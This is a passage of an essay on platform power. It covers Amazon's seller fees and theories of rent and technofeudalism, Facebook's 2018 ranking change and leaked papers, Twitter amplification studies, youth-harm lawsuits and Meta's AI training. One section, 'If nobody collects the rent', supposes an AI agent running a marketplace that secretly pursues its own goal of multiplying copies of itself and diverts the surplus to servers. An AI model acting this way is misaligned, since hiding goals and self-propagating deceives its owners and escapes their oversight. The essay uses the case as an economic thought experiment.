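| Referral fee | $3.00 | Amazon |
| Fulfilment | $5.03 | Amazon, which pays warehouse staff and drivers |
| Advertising | $3.00 | Amazon |
| Spoons and freight (assumed) | $7.00 | Factory and shipping companies |
| Remainder | $1.87 | Seller |

Amazon receives $11.13, or 56 per cent, which is a little high but not unusual. Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon Takes a 50% Cut of Sellers' Revenue*, which draws on the accounts of a sample of sellers, puts the typical total above half. According to the FTC, Amazon's share from sellers who use its fulfilment rose from 27.6 per cent in 2014 to nearly half by 2023. Sellers could once get a prominent place in the search results without paying extra, but shoppers are now 46 times more likely to click on a product if the seller advertises it. Seller fees brought Amazon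 more than $150 billion in 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

Much of this money pays for real work. In its answer to the antitrust suit, Amazon says its fulfilment costs on average 30 per cent less than standard shipping from other large logistics companies. At that rate the spoon seller would pay a rival about $7.19. The FTC objects that sellers need Amazon's fulfilment for their products to qualify for Prime, its subscription scheme, so they can't simply choose the cheapest carrier. Amazon also says it has raised fees slowly. *Update to U.S. Referral and Fulfillment by Amazon fees for 2026* (Mehta, 2025) announced an average increase of eight cents an item.

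The advertising charge is harder to explain as payment for work. In August 2026 the FTC and 22 states brought a second suit, alleging that since 2019 Amazon had secretly added surcharges to the prices its ad auctions produced. One internal document described an "invented auction participant" whose imaginary bid raised the price. At 61 cents a click, the spoon seller would spend $2.44 on advertising and keep $2.43 instead of $1.87. The extra 56 cents she pays buys her nothing. An Amazon employee wrote that the company's benefit "comes at the cost of advertisers".

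Axios' *FTC, 22 states sue Amazon over deceptive advertising practices* (2026) puts the revenue from the alleged practices at over $20 billion. Amazon denies that it misled anyone. It points out that advertisers never pay more than they bid, and estimates that they saved over $8 billion between 2021 and 2025 because it gave places to relevant adverts rather than to the highest bidders. Neither this case nor the antitrust case against Amazon has gone to trial. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports a dispute over whether the antitrust trial should start in late March 2027.

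Amazon's marketplace also affects shoppers who never visit Amazon. The FTC alleges that Amazon punishes sellers who charge less elsewhere by removing them from the "Buy Box", the part of the page where shoppers make nearly 98 per cent of purchases. If the spoon seller opened her own website, she might therefore still charge $20 there, even though she would have no Amazon fees to pay.

### Three kinds of owner

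These critics use "rent" to mean what an owner can charge for access to something that other people need and can't easily get elsewhere. The economist Duncan Foley, whom Morozov quotes in New Left Review, gives the example of a waterfall. The owner does no work but can charge anyone who wants to use the water, because the law lets the owner keep everyone else away.

The economist Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, thinks technology companies own a distinct form of capital, which he calls cloud capital. A loom or a steam engine is a "produced means of production", something people make in order to make other things. In *Cloud capital and the international political economy of Big Tech*, Varoufakis describes cloud capital as a produced means of modifying behaviour. He calls its owners "cloudalists". When a shopper reviews a product, Amazon gets free material for improving its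 recommendations. As shoppers come to rely on the recommendations, Amazon can charge sellers more to appear in them. Varoufakis calls these charges cloud rent, and the people who supply reviews, photographs and videos for nothing "cloud serfs".

Varoufakis concludes that capitalism has given way to "technofeudalism", in which rent matters more than profit. In *Can we escape AI slavery?*, Varoufakis (2026) writes that "once you entered amazon.com, you exited capitalism". He distinguishes profit from rent by how easily a competitor can take the income away. He thinks companies that sell AI subscriptions earn ordinary profits, which the Chinese start-up DeepSeek threatened in January 2025 by offering a similar service free. Amazon's income is safer because neither shoppers nor sellers can easily leave.

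The American Affairs review essay *Technofeudalism versus Total Capitalism* objects that supermarkets have had similar power over their suppliers for decades, and that French farmers were protesting against it in the 1960s. Varoufakis could answer that Amazon can arrange its page for each shopper, while a supermarket shows everyone the same shelves. This difference is real, but it seems a weak basis for declaring a new economic system.

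McKenzie Wark had already suggested in *Capital Is Dead* (2019) that capitalism might be over. Wark divides ruling classes by what they own. Landlords own land, capitalists own factories, and the vectoralist class owns information and the "vector", the infrastructure that stores and moves it. The opposing class, which Wark calls the hacker class, includes anyone who produces new information but doesn't own the means of profiting from it, such as a programmer or a songwriter. In the sale of the spoons, Amazon has an advantage over both the factory and the seller, even though it owns neither the factory nor the goods, because it knows what millions of people searched for and bought, while the seller knows little beyond her own sales.

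Durand agrees with Wark that something new has emerged, but he doubts that information can become the main source of value, since somebody still has to make the spoons. In *Technoféodalisme*, his 2020 book, he distinguishes four kinds of rent, which Morozov summarises:

- Intellectual-property rents come from patents, copyrights and trademarks. Amazon charges a 45 per cent referral fee on accessories for its own devices, and its rights over those devices may help explain why the fee is three times what it charges on spoons.
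- Natural-monopoly rents go to a company that provides infrastructure for a whole supply chain, as Amazon does with its warehouses and search page.
- Dynamic-innovation rents come from valuable data that only one company holds, such as Amazon's records of searches and purchases.
- Intangibles-differential rents arise because some companies can grow more cheaply than others in the same supply chain. Amazon can list another million sets of spoons with the software it already has, but the factory needs more wood and more machines to make them.

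All three theories include an owner in their basic terms, so they depend on a beneficiary more than the other theories do. "Cloudalist" and "vectoralist" name people who gain from owning things, and a rent that nobody receives sounds like a contradiction. By contrast, Zuboff's concept of instrumentarian power is still usable if the money is left out, and the competition Marx describes might continue between companies that nobody owns.

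The owner and the beneficiary can still be different people. A landlord with heavy debts may own an estate but pay all its rent to a bank. The theories can handle that case because the bank's owners gain instead, but they have more difficulty with a case in which nobody receives the rent.

### Rent or ordinary profit

Morozov thinks "rent" is the wrong word for most of what these companies earn. In New Left Review, he asks why Google and Amazon would spend so much if they were like the owner of a waterfall. A rentier could dismiss every employee and still collect rent. Yet Alphabet's research and development spending rose from $16.6 billion in 2017 to $27.5 billion in 2020, and Amazon spent $42.7 billion in 2020 and employed more than a million people.

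Morozov uses the music service Spotify to show how he distinguishes rentiers from capitalist firms. Between 2006 and 2018 Spotify paid $10 billion for licences to play other people's recordings, and in 2020 it lost $810 million. He regards the music labels as the rentiers, because they own the rights, and Spotify as an ordinary capitalist company that buys licences, adds its own work and sells the result.

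These figures show that Amazon is not idle, but they don't show what its charges are for. A landlord may spend heavily on gates and guards that make rent easier to collect but give the tenants nothing. The spoon seller's bill seems to include both service fees and rent. Fulfilment is mostly a service, and a cheap one by Amazon's figures. The 56 cents from the alleged surcharge looks much more like rent. Much of the dispute is about what to call the whole company, but the answer may differ from one fee to the next.

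Durand replied in 2022, also in New Left Review. He conceded that the resemblance to medieval Europe was "distant and incomplete". He used "techno-feudal" to mean an economy in which owners could no longer earn enough by producing ordinary goods, so they relied on political help, such as guaranteed monopolies. He also compared his theory to Pascal's wager, the argument that a believer loses little if God doesn't exist. He argued that if the theory is wrong, the older Marxist criticisms of capitalism still hold, so critics lose nothing by trying it.

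If most of Amazon's income is rent, breaking its monopoly should remove much of the gain. But if it is mostly ordinary profit, a hundred smaller marketplaces might together earn as much and treat their warehouse workers no better, and critics who focused on the monopoly would have lost some time.

The two men returned to the argument in 2025. In *Le Monde diplomatique* that August, Morozov pointed to the $320 billion that Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon planned to invest in AI infrastructure that year, and to their price wars over AI services. He compared cloud computing to the industrial machinery that Siemens sells. In a reply that December, Durand said that feudal lords also tried to outdo each other, with fortifications, wars and lavish parties. Heavy spending shows that companies are competing, but they may be competing to collect tribute.

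That is a good answer to the investment figures, but his own evidence, which concerns the whole economy, is weaker. The productivity slowdown he cites began in the mid-1990s, when Amazon was a new online bookshop, and he grants that inequality, finance and government policy also affect growth.

Jacobin's *How Big Tech Became Part of the State*, which introduces a November 2025 discussion between them, adds a political disagreement. At Donald Trump's inauguration that year, the heads of Amazon, Meta and Google stood near the president. Some observers thought these companies were using the state to collect rents, while others thought the companies' owners had come to pay tribute, in which case part of the gain passes to politicians.

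Amazon's shareholders gain under both Morozov's account and Durand's. But Morozov's would be easier to apply to a company without human owners, because it relies on competition, while Durand's and Varoufakis's rely on somebody's right to charge for access.

### Managers who don't know and engineers in a labyrinth

In his February 2026 essay, Varoufakis makes a claim that is hard to fit into a theory of ruling owners. He writes that Instacart, a grocery delivery company that also supplies pricing software to shops, enables retailers and platforms to collude, "sometimes unbeknownst even to their managers". He gives no example of managers who didn't know, and experiments are needed to establish whether pricing programs collude by themselves.

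By contrast, the FTC says Amazon's managers knew what a program called Project Nessie was doing. In the FTC's account, the program raised prices on products where it predicted that other online shops would follow, and Amazon switched it off when outsiders were paying attention and on again later. The FTC says this earned the company over a billion dollars in extra profit.

If two supermarkets' programs settled on higher prices without anyone noticing, the supermarkets' owners would still make more money, so there would still be a beneficiary. But the managers' ignorance counts against Varoufakis's claim that cloud capital gives its owners a power of command, since owners can hardly command something that nobody in the company knows about.

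Varoufakis also predicts that AI will imprison the engineers who developed it "as well as the rest of us". He compares the engineers to Daedalus, who in Greek myth built the Labyrinth for King Minos and was then trapped in it. The myth itself is consistent with his theory, because Minos owned the Labyrinth and could go on ruling after locking up the engineer who built it.

But Varoufakis doesn't mention anyone in Minos's position who stays free, and his economic forecast suggests that nobody will. He expects technology companies to collect more and more rent while paying relatively little in wages. People will then have less to spend, other companies' profits will fall, and eventually there will be less rent to collect. He compares this to predators that starve after eating too much of their prey, and expects it to end in "systemic collapse". The owners would lose along with everyone else.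 No single company could prevent this by collecting less, because its rivals would collect more. Here he describes impersonal compulsion, with rentiers in the place of Marx's manufacturers.

In *Palantir and the New Order*, an essay first published in April, Varoufakis (2026) again puts the owners in charge. He defines cloud capital as machines that "grant their owners remarkable powers to modify our behaviour", and he calls an ideology that justifies these owners' rule "techlordism". Neoliberals treated the market as infallible, and he thinks techlordists treat a "divine algorithm" the same way. He names the investors Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, and he expects shareholders in Thiel's software company, Palantir, to profit from automated weapons while other people die.

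One can reconcile the two essays by separating income from control. Owners may keep collecting cloud rent for years after they stop understanding or directing what their systems do, as the East India Company's shareholders kept collecting their dividend. But a class that only receives money is weaker than the techlords of the second essay, and its income lasts only as long as the systems keep paying it.

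### If nobody collects the rent

Suppose an AI agent runs a marketplace like Amazon's, setting the fees, holding the auctions and deciding which products each shopper sees. If shareholders still receive what is left over, the theory of rent fits better than before, because shareholders, like the owner of the waterfall, now collect income while the agent does the work.

Now suppose that the agent acts on an unendorsed goal of keeping as many copies of itself running as possible. It hides this from the company and spends all the surplus on servers for the copies. If everything the spoon seller needs to make a sale costs $7 to provide, and she pays $11.13, then $4.13 from each set goes to servers that do nothing for her or the shareholders. The company's accounts show costs of $11.13 per set and no profit.

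Whether she is still paying rent depends on where it is measured. If rent is the owner's income, it is zero. If it is the amount she pays above the cost of providing access, it is still $4.13. The two measures usually match because the owner keeps the difference. In one partial exception, which economists call rent "dissipation", companies spend a million dollars lobbying for a monopoly worth a million. Customers pay the higher price, but the winner may end up no richer.

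The suppliers of the agent's servers and electricity gain almost nothing from the marketplace if they could have sold the same goods to another customer at the same price, so a critic who called them the beneficiaries would have a weak case. They also have no right to charge for entry to the marketplace, so they are not cloudalists in Varoufakis's sense.

If the agent left the money in an account that nobody could open, even the suppliers would no longer benefit. In theory, everyone else's dollars would be worth very slightly more because fewer would be in circulation. This would benefit everyone who holds dollars, including the spoon seller, but nobody would call that group a ruling class.

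The agent might still depend on the legal owner, because Foley's definition refers to enforceable property rights. While the company holds the title, courts will stop a rival from copying its software or occupying its warehouses, and the police will remove intruders from its data centres. The agent can rely on those rights even though the company gets nothing from them. If the company dissolved and no one took over its property, Durand's intellectual-property rents would end first, because nobody could sue. The rents from exclusive data and infrastructure might last as long as the agent could keep other people out by technical means, but they would be rents only in a loose sense, since no law would entitle anyone to charge them.

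Wark's theory fits this case least well. A vectoralist class consists of people with a shared interest in owning information, and one program spending money on copies of itself is not such a class. Wark would still be right that whoever or whatever controls the flow of information has power over the people who need it. Varoufakis's concept of cloud capital still partly applies, since the agent steers what shoppers buy and what sellers charge. Without the owners, though, cloud capital is hard to distinguish from Zuboff's Big Other.

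His forecast of collapse depends even less on a human owner. It depends on whether the money returns to people who will spend it. An agent that bought servers might delay the collapse, because its spending would pay the wages of the people who build them. Hoarding the money would hasten the collapse, whether an agent or a billionaire did it.

The spoon seller's position hardly changes at any stage. She pays $11.13, keeps $1.87 and cannot find as many buyers anywhere else. Varoufakis wants to rethink who should own cloud capital, and a new owner of today's Amazon could lower the seller's fees. In the agent's marketplace, the new owner would first have to find out where the money was going and get the agent to stop sending it there.

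## Facebook's 2018 ranking change and what the leaked documents show

Varoufakis's essays of 2026 leave open whether a platform's owners still direct its systems or only collect the income. Outsiders can seldom tell, because companies keep discussions of these systems private. Facebook is the best-documented exception. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager turned whistleblower, gave Congress a large collection of the company's internal documents, which journalists call the Facebook Papers. Many concern a 2018 change to Facebook's News Feed, the personalised list of posts on which users spent most of their time. Staff described what they hoped the change would do and, within about a year, what it seemed to have done instead.

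### Thirty points for a comment

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced the change in January 2018. He said the News Feed would encourage people to interact with friends and family, because research suggested that passively watching videos was worse for their well-being. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, though he thought the change would be good for the business in the long run.

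Staff also had a more urgent commercial reason, according to documents that Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported on in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and users were posting less about their own lives. Some staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. In a training video, an employee said the company had an "ethical duty" to users, then added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. The public reason may therefore have been sincere, because a company that expects unhappy users to leave has a selfish reason to care whether they are happy.

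Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction (such as "love" or "angry") or a reshare without added text was worth five, and a significant comment was worth 30. The points went up or down depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The company used these points to measure its success, and it arranged the News Feed to favour posts that its software predicted would earn many points.

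Staff chose the points quickly. According to CNN, an employee asked in an internal note from December 2017 how anyone could scientifically determine the value of a like or a comment in little more than a month. A Facebook spokeswoman said the company had drawn on a lot of research and tested several versions. She also denied that MSI was a "sea change", saying the earlier ranking had counted likes, comments and shares too.

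The values matter a great deal, as two invented posts show. One has photographs of a school sports day, the other complains about new parking charges, and a thousand people see each.

| | Sports day | Parking charges |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 200 | 50 |
| Emoji reactions | 10 | 30 |
| Reshares without text | 2 | 10 |
| Significant comments | 2 | 15 |
| Total at one point each | 214 | 105 |
| Total at the 2018 values | 320 | 700 |

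The photographs get twice as many responses, but the complaint gets more than twice as many points. Its 15 comments alone bring in 450. They would have brought in just as much if the commenters had been congratulating one another instead of quarrelling. (Facebook later planned to stop counting bullying and "engagement bait" towards MSI, according to the guide to the papers by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*.)

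### What the staff found

The change worked commercially. Tests in August 2018 found that people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly than before and the number of daily users mostly improved. People also found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

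That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its most divisive material was now doing best. A BuzzFeed post mocking white people had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking the post or arguing about race. Peretti had a stake in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of the year. But a team of Facebook's own data scientists echoed his complaint in a memo, which said the company's approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. They put much of the blame on the formula's weighting of reshares, because misinformation and violent material were unusually common among them.

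Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50 to 80 per cent negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid them but "you use what works". The researchers wrote this up in April 2019, having heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

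Parties have an obvious reason to blame Facebook for their own nastiness, and nobody seems to have checked the Polish estimate against the posts. Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, has a more objective figure. It found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose 43 per cent over 15 months. But that period began after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017 and before Facebook changed its ranking, so the change may have had little to do with the rise. The parties' complaints are still some evidence, because they came from several countries and the parties were admitting to conduct that made them look bad.

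The Polish party had two of the four roles in an exercise of algorithmic power, because Facebook's ranking formula changed what the party said and the party gained readers by saying it. If its rivals did the same, the party may have gained nothing overall.

### The angry reaction

Much of the public criticism in 2021 concerned a smaller detail, the weight given to the angry emoji. Like every emoji reaction, it counted for five likes. Nieman Lab (2021) explains that Facebook chose this value because it thought a reaction suggested a stronger emotional response to a post than a like did. Some staff responsible for content quality worried about rewarding anger, and managers gave them a mixed response.

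A writer at the Cato Institute defended the company by arguing that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so the extra points did far more to promote affection than anger. This is true of the total number of points, but the News Feed ranks individual posts against one another, and a reaction that is rare across Facebook may be common under a post about abortion or parking charges.

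Facebook eventually relented and cut the value of reactions. By September 2020, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a reaction was worth between zero and two points, and an angry one was worth zero. This wouldn't have changed the order of the two invented posts. If every reaction to the complaint about parking charges was angry, its score would fall to 550 points, and the photographs, at two points per reaction, would fall to 290. To put the photographs back above the complaint, Facebook would also have had to cut the value of a comment from 30 points to less than 10. Comments probably mattered more than the angry emoji, though the emoji was easy to campaign against.

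### A fix that went only part of the way

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Staff later focused on "downstream MSI", the part of the formula that estimated how many comments and shares a post would attract if it was passed on. The software used this estimate, along with a prediction of how a person might respond to the post, to decide whether to show it to them.

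The two posts roughly illustrate the effect. The complaint scores 0.70 points for each person who sees it, and 1 per cent of them reshare it. If each reshare leads to further interactions worth 400 points, that adds 4 points, for a total of 4.70. The photographs score 0.32 points directly, and only 0.2 per cent of people reshare them. If each of those reshares leads to another 50 points, the total is 0.42. The complaint now leads by about eleven to one. Without the downstream part, it would still lead, but only by about two to one.

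In early tests on posts about health and civic matters, reducing downstream MSI also reduced false content. Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. In April, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other content. Facebook was already making similar changes in a few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar. After the meeting she wrote to colleagues, "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". He was willing to test the idea, she said, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

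This is the best evidence in the papers of a deliberate choice. Staff had identified the harm and tested a remedy, and Zuckerberg, who had the power to adopt it everywhere, set a condition that protected engagement. But the evidence is Stepanov's account of what Zuckerberg said, and Hagey and Horwitz do not report how much engagement would have been lost. He had also accepted the change where the danger seemed greatest.

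The condition concerned MSI rather than money. The two were probably connected, since Facebook earned nearly all of its $86 billion revenue in 2020 from advertising and had warned investors that lower engagement could seriously harm its results. But MSI was supposed to stand for meaningful contact between people, and Zuckerberg was protecting the measure after his staff had reported that it also rewarded outrage. Staff also did not fully understand engagement, and a data scientist wrote in a 2020 memo that they had "never really figured out" why it fell in 2017.

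In August 2021 Facebook said it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the disadvantages of relying on engagement for sensitive subjects like these now outweighed the benefits. He also said that people will find ways to exploit any system that optimises for something, and that Facebook had a team working on this. Andy Stone, a spokesman, denied that a ranking change had caused the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a fair answer to anyone who blames Facebook for polarisation as a whole, but the data scientists had made the narrower claim that the formula rewarded divisive posts.

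Haugen copied only documents she could reach and thought important, and journalists then chose what to report. Some of the documents give only one employee's opinion. In a presentation called "Is Ranking Good?", for example, an employee argued that ranking let bad content spread further, and colleagues disagreed in the comments. The documents can establish that staff warned managers about a problem. They are much weaker evidence of how often managers ignored such warnings, because cases that were handled well were less likely to be leaked.

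### Engineers who could not trace the data

Facebook could adjust the value of a comment at will, but it had much less control over its users' data. In 2022 Vice published a document that privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising team had written the year before. The engineers said they lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how the company's systems used data, so they could not confidently promise a regulator that Facebook would not use a given kind of data for a given purpose. They compared the data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake, and asked how anyone could get the ink back into the bottle.

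Two Facebook engineers gave a similar account to a court in March 2022. They described systems too complex for the company's own staff to understand fully, according to a news report quoted in *Facebook Has No Idea What Data It Has*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2022).

The engineers couldn't make a promise that European law requires. Under the EU's data protection regulation, a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and not reuse it for incompatible ones. Facebook had earlier suggested friends and targeted adverts using phone numbers that people gave it to secure their accounts. A Facebook spokesperson said the document left out the company's many existing controls and so wasn't evidence that the company had broken the law. Company representatives conceded that Facebook did not have technical control over every piece of data.

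Both the engineers and the company had reasons to stress the difficulty. The engineers were asking for investment, and a former employee told Vice that the confusion gave Facebook legal cover, since it could plausibly claim not to know what data it held. But the problem seems to have been real. Meta, as the company is now called, later spent several years just listing and labelling its millions of data stores and AI models, according to its description of its data-tracing tools (Meta, 2025).

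Meta's example is a user who enters a religion on Facebook's dating service. One tool analyzes the company's code to work out where that entry could go. Another samples live traffic and looks for the same value at the source and the possible destination. Finding the user's entry, "Buddhist", in a log is strong evidence that the data went there. But if the system turns two religions into the number 2 before storing them, the tool finds no match and a person has to investigate. In 2025 Meta was still extending these tools to more of its systems.

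Facebook's engineers could not do what regulators expected in 2021, partly because the company had not yet paid for the means to do it. This inability is a poor excuse if the company could have foreseen the problem and built its systems differently. Meanwhile, Facebook made money from systems whose use of data its engineers could not fully trace. This is compatible with Zuboff's theory, since a company may profit from personal data without knowing exactly which data produced the profit.

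### A political tilt that Twitter could not explain

Twitter had a better way of finding out what its ranking did. When it introduced a personalised feed in 2016, it left a random 1 per cent of users on the old feed, which simply put the newest posts first. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared these users with a sample of those who had the ranked feed. Most of the researchers worked for Twitter. They calculated how much the ranking amplified a group of politicians as

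$$\text{amplification} = \frac{\text{share of ranked-feed users who saw their tweets}}{\text{share of newest-first users who saw their tweets}} - 1$$

"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" examined tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In every country except Germany, where the difference was not statistically significant, Twitter's ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its rival on the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking increased the reach of Liberal tweets by 43 per cent and Conservative tweets by 167 per cent, compared with the chronological feed. Across the countries studied, the ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

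Oddly, party membership made no detectable difference to individual politicians. Huszár and colleagues explain this by the overlap between politicians' audiences. If the ranking brings two politicians 50 new readers each, their party gains 100 readers if they are all different people but only 50 if both politicians reach the same people, while each politician gains 50 either way.

Huszár and colleagues measured the tilt but could not explain it. They suggested that parties might use Twitter differently, and left the cause to further research. The experiment also had flaws. People on the old feed still saw posts by friends who had the ranked one, which probably made the measured effect too small. Twitter had also used the experiment's results to improve its ranking, so the ranking kept changing during the study.

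*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) came closer to explaining the right's advantage, in a later version of the feed. It compared what the same American users would see with and without ranking in February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter. Ranking again favored accounts on the right, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for how agitating the posts were, whether the accounts were verified, and whether Musk had replied to or reposted them. In a politically balanced group of 376 users, Musk's own posts appeared in 94 people's newest-first feeds and 179 people's ranked feeds.

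These are correlations, and Musk's attention can't explain the results from 2020, when he did not own the company. The 2023 figures do show that one person both owned the platform and gained visibility from its ranking. They can't show whether he asked for that visibility, since his was already the account that most participants followed.

The Canadian Conservatives in 2020 are more like the alarm seller in the port town. They gained readers from a formula they did not control, and nothing in the study suggests that Twitter intended this. A critic who inferred a plan from their gain would probably have been wrong.

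### Documents from the lawsuits over minors

Lawsuits have since produced a second large set of internal documents. US school districts, families and state governments sued Meta, Google (which owns YouTube), TikTok and Snap for harming young people. The Markup's *'We're basically pushers'* (2026) describes the two main groups of cases, one in federal court and one in California's state courts. These documents are also a selection, and a more hostile one. Many come from the *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief written to persuade a judge that there was enough evidence for a trial. The docket of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists many of Meta's exhibits as only partially unsealed.

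Some of the documents concern the company's aims. Tech Oversight (2026), a campaign group, lists a 2016 email saying that "Mark" had made teenagers the company's top priority for the first half of 2017. Another document discusses "School Blasts", a plan to win more high school users by sending them mass notifications during the school day. Such notifications would be deliberate, so explaining them doesn't require a theory of unintended effects.

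Other documents concern research on harm. In a 2020 study called Project Mercury, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen looked at what happened when people stopped using Facebook. According to the court filings described by Carrier Management (2025), people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then cancelled further work. The plaintiffs call the findings causal evidence of harm. Meta's answer, as HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression* reports it, is that the study's methods were flawed. (Reuters, which broke the story, later corrected its report to remove references to Instagram, so the study says nothing directly about that app.)

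Meta's criticism of the study may have been fair, since people who give up Facebook for a study know they have done so, and those who expect to feel better may say they do. But researchers usually respond to a flawed study of an important question by running a better one. Meta stopped instead, which limited what it could later be said to have known. Because managers can choose how much to find out, ignorance is a less reliable defence.

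The evidence about the other companies is thinner. *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that in October 2025 lawyers showed a Los Angeles court YouTube documents stating that people who watch videos for a quick lift in mood can become addicted, and Meta documents linking beauty filters to body dissatisfaction. The plaintiffs' main allegation about TikTok in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025) is that the company influenced the National PTA, an American association of parents and teachers, to support it publicly on safety. If true, this reflects badly on TikTok's public relations but is little evidence of whether the company understood its ranking system.

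Instagram's former head of safety, Jayakumar, testified that Instagram suspended accounts only at their 17th violation of its rules on prostitution and sexual solicitation, according to filings reported by KGUN 9. Somebody must have set that threshold. It was as easy to change as the value of a comment in the ranking, and lowering it would have required no new understanding of the software.

The courts have partly accepted the plaintiffs' case. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Campaigners welcomed the verdict, as well as one in New Mexico the day before (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The judge refused to overturn the $6 million Los Angeles verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed that July (Associated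 Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). In the federal cases, the judge rejected the argument by all four companies that they should win without a trial. She let a Kentucky school district's claims against them go forward but did not find them liable (*Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*).

In August 2026, a week into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) compares this with the company's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, so the payment equals about a month's revenue. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, had testified that the company put profit before safety and tracked how often and for how long people used its products. He pointed out that Meta earns nothing from people while they are away from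 its apps. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun to defend the company's record when the settlement ended the trial. The jury therefore never decided who was right, and the settlement doesn't settle the question either, because a company may settle to avoid the risk of a larger penalty.

The terms are more informative than the sum. Meta agreed to put a hard cap on young people's daily use, limit features such as "like" counts, and stop push notifications during school hours on weekdays. It could evidently have stopped those notifications at any time since School Blasts was conceived.

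### Knowing, being able and being willing

One can read this history as that of a company that knew what it was doing and chose profit, or of one that could not predict how its own system would behave. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, supports the second reading. He said the company had hoped the 2018 change would bring people together, but that the platform had become too complex for it to see how the change might backfire. Other staff also found ranking hard to understand. One wrote a post lamenting the loss of an internal tool that explained why a post had ranked where it did.

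But people can know a ranking system's general tendency without being able to explain a particular post's position. By 2019 Facebook's staff knew that the ranking tended to promote outrage, and by spring 2020 they had a way to reduce some of it. Barnes's account is therefore plausible for January 2018, when staff had just over a month to choose the numbers, but it does not explain Zuckerberg's decision in April 2020. The first reading fits that decision much better, though even then "chose engagement" is closer to the evidence than "chose profit".

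The two readings also merge three questions that can have different answers: whether a company knows of an effect, whether it can change it, and whether it will accept the losses from doing so. Twitter knew about the political tilt and could have removed it by returning everyone to the newest-first feed. This would probably have reduced usage, since a Facebook employee wrote that usage dropped immediately wherever Facebook turned ranking off. Twitter apparently did not know how to remove the tilt and keep the rest of the ranking. Facebook could make that kind of targeted change with downstream MSI, but was unwilling to make it everywhere. With user data, Facebook lacked the ability it needed, and later spent money to gain some of it. Managers under pressure from competitors may be less willing to accept losses, but Facebook accepted them for health and civic posts, so it had some room to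 choose.

Zuboff's claim that companies author the logic of their systems thus holds for the points Facebook gave a comment, but not for all the effects of those points. Nobody at Facebook is on record as wanting a Polish party to become more negative. But the company's gain helps to explain why it kept most of the formula after staff reported that one had. A critic of Facebook needs a beneficiary more to explain the company's refusal in 2020 than to explain the outrage in 2018.

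It is less clear that Facebook gained from the outrage itself. The August 2018 tests measured the effect of the whole change, including the posts from close friends that people liked. If angry posts were driving some users away, as that summer's surveys might suggest, the company could have been losing money on those posts while gaining from the rest of the change. Facebook could have tested this by removing the downstream boost for a random group of users and counting how many left over the next year. A short test would tend to miss the loss, because quarrels produce comments the same day, while users who tire of them may take months to leave.

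## Personal data as training material for AI models

For years Facebook's software had used people's posts to decide what others would see and which adverts to put beside them. On 27 May 2025 Meta also began using public posts by its European users to train its AI models. Training yields a different kind of product, an AI model, and the profit is less certain than in advertising. Critics of data collection still mostly treat it as one more way for technology companies to profit from what people do online.

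### The Cologne ruling

Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (April 2025) announced that the company would train its AI models on public posts and comments by adults in the EU, and on people's questions to its assistant, Meta AI. Meta argued that its models needed this data to handle dialects, local knowledge and national differences in humour, and it promised to honour objections submitted through a form. It also pointed out that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data.

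Meta had meant to start using European data for AI a year earlier, but European privacy law delayed it, as Fortune (2025) reported. Noyb, a Vienna campaign group led by the activist Max Schrems, had complained to regulators. In Arab News' *Meta faces row over plan to use European data for AI*, Schrems calls the plans "neither legal nor necessary" and says that Meta could have asked people for consent. Meta has about 400 million users in Europe, and he thinks the consent of 10 per cent would be plenty.

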